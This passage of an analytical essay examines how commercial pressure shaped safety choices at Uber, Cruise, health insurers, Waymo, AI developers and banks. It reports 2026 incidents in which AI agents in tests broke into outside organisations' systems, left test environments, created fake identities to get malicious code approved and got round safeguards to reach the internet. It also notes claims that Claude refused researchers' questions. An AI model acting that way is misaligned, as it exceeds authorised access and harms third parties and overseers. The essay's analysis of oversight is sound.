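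There is much less evidence of commercial pressure at Uber than at Boeing. Uber told investigators that moving to one operator per car let it increase the number of test vehicles. The same staff could run up to twice as many cars and so collect data for its product faster. The NTSB did not report any manager ordering staff to ignore a danger to beat a rival. However, Uber's self-driving division, which employed more than 1,000 people, had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

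The test record before the crash would have given managers little warning. Since September 2016, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car had hit something in only two, neither of which involved a pedestrian. A manager could have concluded from those figures that one operator was enough.

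Uber stopped testing on all public roads the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. When Uber resumed in December, it put two people in each car again and restricted testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It also set up a safety department separate from the development team and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber's own simulation indicated that its new software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

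Herzberg had crossed where pedestrians were supposed to yield, and drugs may have impaired her judgment. The NTSB listed this as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had issued only voluntary guidance. One of the NTSB's recommendations, which NHTSA (2020) answered in a letter, was to require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing such systems on public roads.

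### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had gone further than Uber by removing the operator from the car. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed it to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told Cruise to halve its fleet.

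On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked and hit her, then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. It tried to pull over, as its program required after such a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Nobody was in the car to check underneath it before it moved again. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

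In 2021, General Motors told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. In 2023, Cruise was expanding into new cities while losing hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. This is evidence of pressure to grow quickly, but it does not establish that anyone left the pedestrian-detection problem unsolved to save time. A human driver had also caused the original collision.

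The evidence is stronger about what Cruise did afterwards. Its first written report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, sometimes interrupted by a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging themselves. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million.

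Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, so a regulator that could halt the service had much more power over the company than a court that could only fine it. California suspended the permits three weeks after the accident, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion.

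### Algorithms that help decide who gets care

Health insurers face a different incentive, because an error that denies care saves them money. The disputed systems include nH Predict, a tool used by a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with past patients. The insurer Cigna used PxDx, which flagged claims in which the test or treatment did not match the listed diagnosis.

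In both cases a doctor was supposed to check the decision. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI. It also said the tool did not stop anyone from getting care because it applied to treatment patients had already received, though those patients could still have to pay the bill.

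A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023 alleges that the company used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and cut off payment for elderly patients who still needed nursing care. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Even if the 90% figure is right, it is not the tool's overall error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. UnitedHealth says that the tool helps staff plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed claims for breach of contract and bad faith to continue and dismissed the others, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

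*Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined records provided by insurers. It found that UnitedHealth's rate of denying requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. The figures don't show how many denials were wrong, or how many would have happened without the software.

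The small number of appeals matters because an insurer has to correct only the errors that patients challenge. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses $10,000 of care to each of 100 patients. If ten of them appeal and nine win, the insurer pays $90,000 and keeps $910,000. Having a doctor examine each case properly would cost the insurer that $910,000 plus the doctor's salary, so it would lose money even if the doctor worked for free. Since 2024, federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, have required insurers to base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and not on an algorithm alone. This requirement helps only if the doctor who signs the decision has time to disagree with the software.

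### When the automated driver is safer

More autonomy can also save lives. In Senate testimony about the Tempe crash, the NTSB said that 36,560 people had died on US roads in 2018, most of them in crashes directly linked to human error, and that automated vehicles could significantly reduce the toll. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, has since driven far enough to test that expectation.

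In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. Their data covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. For the human drivers, they used police records from the same areas, adjusted for unreported injuries and for Waymo driving more in some parts of a city than in others. They counted every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

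| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% fewer |
| Suspected serious injury or death, all types | 85% fewer |

The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the analysis because the company publishes the underlying crash data and US regulators require it to report crashes. The figures for human drivers are less certain, since they depend on estimates of how many injuries go unreported. Still, unreported injuries could not plausibly explain a difference as large as 92%. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re, which used liability claims instead of police reports, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

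The result for serious injuries is less precise because such crashes are rare, and the plausible range is from about 40% to 99% fewer. Deaths are even rarer. US drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have fewer than one over the distance in the study. Waymo would have to drive several times as far before anyone could say much about deaths. The study covered ordinary streets in four mostly warm and dry cities, so the results may not hold on motorways or in snow.

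An average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025 Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, and Waymo recalled its software in December. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph estimate came from Waymo's own model, and NHTSA opened an investigation. If Waymo is right, automation reduced the harm. The school-bus fault is more worrying, because every car in the fleet runs the same software and will tend to repeat the mistake until Waymo corrects it.

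Waymo is also under growing commercial pressure. In February 2026 it announced that it had raised $16 billion and was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the car, and started removing the employees from some cars in January 2026. By then it had driven far fewer driverless miles than Waymo, too few to support a comparison like Waymo's. Outsiders therefore could not assess the evidence behind Tesla's decision, though it may still have been right.

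### What separated the careful firms from the careless?

A shortage of money does not explain why some of these companies neglected safety and others did not. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites research by the economist William Lazonick showing that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded to connect MCAS to both sensors. Cruise and Waymo both had rich parent companies willing to lose billions. The statistical studies of airlines and factories found that firms in financial trouble tend to neglect safety, but Boeing, Cruise and Waymo all had plenty of cash.

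How much regulators could find out seems to have mattered more than how much regulation there was. People died in aviation, which has some of the strictest safety rules of any industry, and in Arizona, which had almost no rules for test cars. Waymo and Cruise operated in San Francisco under the same state rules, so the amount of regulation does not explain the difference between them. The FAA let Boeing employees certify parts of the aircraft on its behalf, and at least four of them knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". California could act against Cruise quickly because it could suspend a permit, but it needed to see the whole video first.

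Uber offers the best evidence about management because we can compare the same firm before and after a fatal crash. Federal law was much the same in December 2018 as in March, and Uber was still developing the same product. Yet it restored the second operator, kept Volvo's automatic braking on, and made safety staff independent of the engineers they were checking. The managers could have done all of this earlier. They did it after a woman had died, a state had suspended Uber's permission to test, and investigators were asking questions, so carelessness now harmed the company.

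Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, tested for years with people behind the wheel before it opened fully driverless rides to the public in 2020. Boeing and Uber, by contrast, gave their systems more authority, or removed a human check, when their own records already suggested that people would not catch the errors. Boeing's records included the simulator test, and Uber's included the list of operators caught using their phones. A firm that is about to remove a reviewer from an AI agent can look in its own records for the errors the reviewer has been catching, and work out what will catch them once the reviewer is gone.

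These cases can't show how common carelessness is, since investigators wrote about Boeing, Uber and Cruise only because someone had been hurt. Waymo is a single company, and its good record may be due as much to better technology as to patience. A firm with a weaker system might wait just as long and still be dangerous, but its managers would be more likely to discover the danger during testing, while someone was still in the driver's seat.

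## How have AI developers acted under the same pressure?

AI developers sell autonomous systems to other firms and are among the first to use them. Their staff run agents that write code, carry out experiments and help train the next model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind it. A developer whose agents need less approval may finish its next model sooner, which is a large advantage when rivals are close behind.

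### A lead of a few months

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Large sums depend on that lead. A source told Reuters in August that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year. The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in the same month, up from just over $20 billion in 2025. On November 19 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes as the largest such sale in history. The article's Chinese edition, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, gives the company's value at the sale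 as about $1.5 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic had only just managed two profitable quarters in a row but was telling investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Investors were therefore paying for future growth, which a slower company might not deliver.

Limited computing power adds to the pressure, because developers need it both to serve customers and to train new models. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was using so much capacity. A company in that position gives up sales whenever it reserves computers for safety tests.

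### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition has most clearly affected what developers promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced them with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

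Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures, but promises to stay in line with them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

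Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plan on AI that could replace all of a developer's researchers or greatly speed up AI progress. It recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the system is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the findings for outside review. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

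Anthropic had another reason for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare it, which could mislead outsiders about the risk. The objection is sensible, but it also shows how strong the commercial pressure was, since the rule failed because obeying it would have cost so much.

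Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, accepts that the change will upset some people. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He takes responsibility for the change and blames Anthropic for giving the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. Readers of the post still disagreed about whether the company had promised that.

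OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had already addressed the same situation in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. That last condition alone would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than the rival's, however weak those were. The condition about overall risk might prevent such a large reduction, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

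These clauses show that competition has weakened commitments, but they don't show that it has removed safeguards. Anthropic writes that the race it fears "has not yet arisen", and it still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. As in the earlier two-firm game, a conditional promise can even help if each firm can see that the other is being careful. But if neither can see what the other is doing, both can be careless without breaking their promises.

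### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists further cases from August. A Meta model breached an outside company during a security test, and a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI left its test environment to look up answers. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had created fake online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code.

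The agents had more access than they needed. They were supposed to solve test problems inside closed environments, which did not require reaching other organisations' systems. TechTarget attributes several of the incidents to unintended openings, such as an internet connection or a configuration error. OWASP would still count such access as excessive permissions. As in the Replit case, telling an agent not to do something was less reliable than making the action impossible.

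The developers were also slow to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until July 20. One of Anthropic's incidents went undetected for months. UA.News, citing Euronews, also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into US and Australian government websites. The victims of these intrusions had no say over the agents' permissions and could not count on the developers to warn them promptly.

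None of these explanations includes commercial pressure. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute, but he does not say that haste caused the Hugging Face attack. He attributes the danger to capable agents pursuing goals that nobody gave them. He also argues that the attack was not one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

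Competition may still have contributed. A developer in a hurry has less time to check a test environment, and the same kind of mistake at several rivals suggests a common cause. But that cause could equally be models improving faster than anyone's methods of containing them. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need internal messages like the ones that exposed Boeing's reasons for playing down MCAS, or evidence that someone asked for more time and did not get it.

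### What the developers stopped

Developers held back after these incidents. On August 18, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

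OpenAI stopped again in September, when it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

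On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model. He wrote that the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to other projects, including alignment.

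| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | What had happened beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until August 28 | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models broke into three organisations' systems |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model gained unauthorised internet access |
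| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The first four cases fit the theory that firms become careful once carelessness starts to hurt them. Self-interest is enough to explain the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers who bought an agent that ignored its limits would suffer much of the damage themselves and would know to blame OpenAI, so OpenAI's share of the loss in the review rule would be high.

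The November delay is harder to explain this way, since no incident prompted it and no policy required it. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. In April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, according to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The delay was therefore voluntary, which makes it easier to abandon than a promised one, and Anthropic alone decides whether its security has improved enough for training to start.

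It is also hard to say how much these delays set the companies back. Lotz reports that both acknowledge that the delays hurt their competitive position. But Anthropic kept selling its existing products and continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei says will make up for part of the lost time. A company short of computers may also be able to serve customers with some of the capacity left idle by a training pause, which would offset part of the loss.

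Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News. But a broker also recommended the shares for the first time that day, and the company joined a widely followed stock index, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

### Can developers race to be safer?

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a developer that ignores their concerns may lose them to a rival, just as a careless firm may lose customers.

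The evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own account. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi raises the possibility that candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Amodei admits that a company has more influence on others if it leads, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

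In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, so competition appeared to have raised the standard. By December, though, thezvi judged that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because both had trade secrets to protect. If that is right, competition also limited how far the companies carried out their promises.

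Amodei's proposals for legislation give a rough idea of how much further a company would go if its rivals had to follow. Anthropic is voluntarily adopting a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. UA.News reports that Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every leading developer. That is about four to six times as long. Some of the difference may come from caution about an untested rule, but it is also what one would expect if competition made Anthropic less careful than it would like to be.

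*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter in which 1,224 AI industry employees wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Siddiqui reports that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rivals, at a staff meeting in September. Such an agreement might break competition law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.

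Other companies see less need for coordination. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay supports the view that a firm can have enough reason to be careful without an agreement, but it does not show that every firm does, or that Meta would have waited as long if a rival had been about to release a better model. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also disagrees with calls to slow down. Nvidia sells chips for training models, so it would lose orders if developers trained fewer of them.

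### A customer that wanted fewer limits

In most of the cases so far, a firm chose how much autonomy to grant and other people wanted it to grant less, but in Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, the customer wanted the seller to remove limits. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the department pressed for "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

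Negotiations broke down, and in March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed it to stop using the company's products and to bar its contractors from using them. The declaration rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged both grounds. In August a federal judge in California struck down the declaration made under the first law as unlawful retaliation against the company for speaking publicly about how governments should use AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

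Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The law did not require the department to show that Anthropic meant any harm, though the dissenting judge thought it did. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable.

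The department's argument deserves attention because a limit on an AI system can cause harm as well as prevent it. A soldier who relies on a system that stops working may be in more danger than one who never had it. But this argument applies more to a model that refuses unpredictably than to a contract that excludes autonomous weapons from the start, because commanders can plan around a restriction they know about. The two sides also disagreed about who should set the limits. The government would decide within the law under "all lawful uses", while Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions of its own.

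The case is unusually good evidence that restraint cost a developer money. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not to its public campaigning. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* puts the lost contract at $200 million. That is about a quarter of 1% of what Anthropic raised in November, but the full cost is larger because military contractors now have reason to avoid Claude too. About eight months after the declaration, the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic was still contesting the ruling in mid-November.

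A refusal like this protects the public only if the customer cannot easily buy the same thing elsewhere. The leading developers are a few months apart, so a customer that wants fewer restrictions may not have to wait long for another seller. That gives each seller a reason to agree to the customer's terms.

### Why did they hold back?

Conscience is the simplest explanation for the refusal and for the November delay, since both set Anthropic back and no regulator had demanded either. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The critic thezvi agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't. Conscience is also hard to separate from reputation, because a company that depends on the public's confidence can gain it through restraint. Altman said in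 September that focusing on safety would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence in US companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Fear of liability is a weaker explanation. Amodei wants new AI laws to leave existing liability in place, so that obeying the new laws would not protect a company from being sued. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would more naturally ask for that protection. However, he favours making developers pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, and a well-publicised delay to improve security would then be useful evidence in court. Liability may also matter more later. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and liability on that scale might bankrupt a developer.

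Regulators were not forcing developers to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Apart from some state laws and the voluntary White House Accord, developers mostly set their own pace. The prospect of regulation may have influenced them more. Lotz notes that when the November essays appeared, the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing. A developer that expects a law has reason to look responsible before it passes and to help write it.

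The most cynical explanation is that the leaders want to hold back their rivals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Karpf makes a milder point, noting that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Slowing down could also please investors. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so developers could reach steady profits sooner if they did not have to keep racing. Amodei wrote in his first essay that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

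The list of supporters doesn't fully fit this explanation. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch up. If slowing down mainly protected the leaders, the companies trailing them should have objected. Zuckerberg did, but Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both expressed support. However, supporting an essay doesn't commit a company to slowing down, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk's reply was only three words long and that xAI had raised $20 billion to develop AI faster.

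Anthropic's own delay is better evidence, because a company trying only to protect its lead would not normally slow down alone. It might if it saw a high risk of shared disaster, which gives even profit-maximising firms a reason to slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. The delay also cost little enough that the benefit to Anthropic's reputation might alone justify it, particularly less than two weeks after a record share sale.

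Anthropic will face a harder test in January. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if its security has not improved enough by then. If a rival releases a stronger model in the meantime, Anthropic will lose customers as well as time by waiting longer. Outside evaluators with enough access could then judge whether it resumed training because its safeguards were ready or because it had fallen behind.

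## What makes firms hold back, and which rules would change their choice?

Like some AI developers, large US banks held back in 2026, and by October they were blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts. Gulf News reports that some customers had given AI assistants their usernames and passwords, and that some agents then attempted actions that seemed to go beyond what the customers had asked for. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers can let approved services see some of their information. The brokerage Charles Schwab is developing a controlled way for customers to connect AI tools, with restrictions on riskier actions such as moving money.

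Banks also restricted their own agents. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that banks were limiting how long agents can keep working and which systems they can reach. The Hindustan Times version also describes limits on how much work an agent can do, "kill switches" for disconnecting a faulty one, and backup processes for jobs such as fraud detection. None of these banks had suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face, and there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money to outside agents.

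The limits the banks put on their own agents are better evidence of restraint than their blocks on outside agents, because a bank that limits its own agent gives up some of the work it wanted the agent to do. A bank loses little by blocking an outside agent and may even protect itself from competition, since an assistant that compares interest rates could move a customer's savings elsewhere.

### Why banks?

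A bank bears much of the loss when a payment goes wrong. US banks generally have to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but it is unclear who should pay when the customer has given an AI agent the password. Supervisors can also examine a bank's controls before anything has gone wrong. Banks have to record what an agent did and whether a person approved it, so a manager who removed the approval step could be held responsible later, even after receiving a bonus for the savings.

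Several of the banks also learned from another company's accident by setting up teams to study how OpenAI's models had got round their restrictions and whether the same could happen in their own systems. Replit and Uber added safeguards only after their own systems had done damage.

These reasons are inferences, because Reuters' sources explained what prompted the new limits but not why banks responded. Other firms are cautious too. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a survey of 500 large organisations by HfS Research and Infosys, an IT services company. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys sells help with such problems, but the result is still useful to compare with the Illumio survey, in which 70%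 of firms had given AI more authority within a year.

### Making firms pay for the harm

Liability is the most direct way to give other firms some of the reasons to hold back that banks already have. The account-changes firm from the earlier example dropped its clerk's $2 review, which prevented $3 of expected harm, because it bore only 30% of the loss. It would keep the review if it bore more than two-thirds. Liability raises the firm's share by letting victims recover their losses, but only when they notice the harm, sue and win.

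Under negligence, a smaller share is enough to make the firm keep the clerk, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose courts regard the clerk's review as reasonable care, and damages are the firm's only loss from errors. Without review, the average task causes $5 of harm, and the firm pays its share of that. With review, it pays the clerk $2 and no damages, so it keeps the clerk once its share exceeds 40%. Under strict liability, the firm would still pay for the errors the clerk missed, so its share would have to be higher before it kept the clerk. At a share of 30%, the firm drops the review under either rule.

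California has removed one defense that firms could use to limit their share of liability. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or show that someone else was at fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that the law does not create strict liability, so a firm can still defend itself by showing that it tested and supervised the system properly.

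A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after a death in the family and claim a discount within 90 days. The airline then refused the discount. The tribunal called the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88, roughly the extra fare he had paid.

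Moffatt recovered his loss, but few people would go to a tribunal for $650. If only one misled passenger in ten did, the airline would pay for a tenth of the harm, even if the law were clear. Companies may not sue either. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue OpenAI.

Courts can make up for missing claims by awarding more than the victim lost. If three in ten of the account-changes firm's victims sued and won, an award of about 2.2 times each victim's loss would bring the firm's share of the losses to two-thirds. Such awards can be large. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system had bent down to pick up a phone. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model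 S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla was still appealing in November, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

Tesla's total bill is 5.7 times the compensation. A multiple that high would make a firm pay for exactly the harm it causes only if the firm escaped paying for more than four in five of its accidents. Fatal crashes rarely go unnoticed, so this argument for large awards fits Tesla less well than it fits a debt collector whose false demands nobody traces. Courts also award punitive damages to punish bad conduct.

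Liability is harder to establish when an agent harms a stranger in an unexpected way. *The Indian Express* explains that the main US law against hacking requires intent, and that no court has decided how this applies when a program breaks in without anyone intending it. A negligence claim is the more likely route, but the victim must show that the developer or deployer failed to guard against foreseeable harm. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* gives an example from a discussion paper by a working group in Singapore. A user tells an agent to book a class at midnight, the server holding her data is down, and the agent hacks it and leaks other people's information. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so each reported incident makes it easier to argue that the next one was.

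Lawmakers are trying to close these gaps. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two US senators announced in October. The bill could expose builders and business users of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking. In the European Union, member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a new product liability law. It lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the law raised the share of the loss borne by the firm in the account-changes example from 30% to 70%, each review would save the firm $2.10, just enough to justify keeping the clerk.

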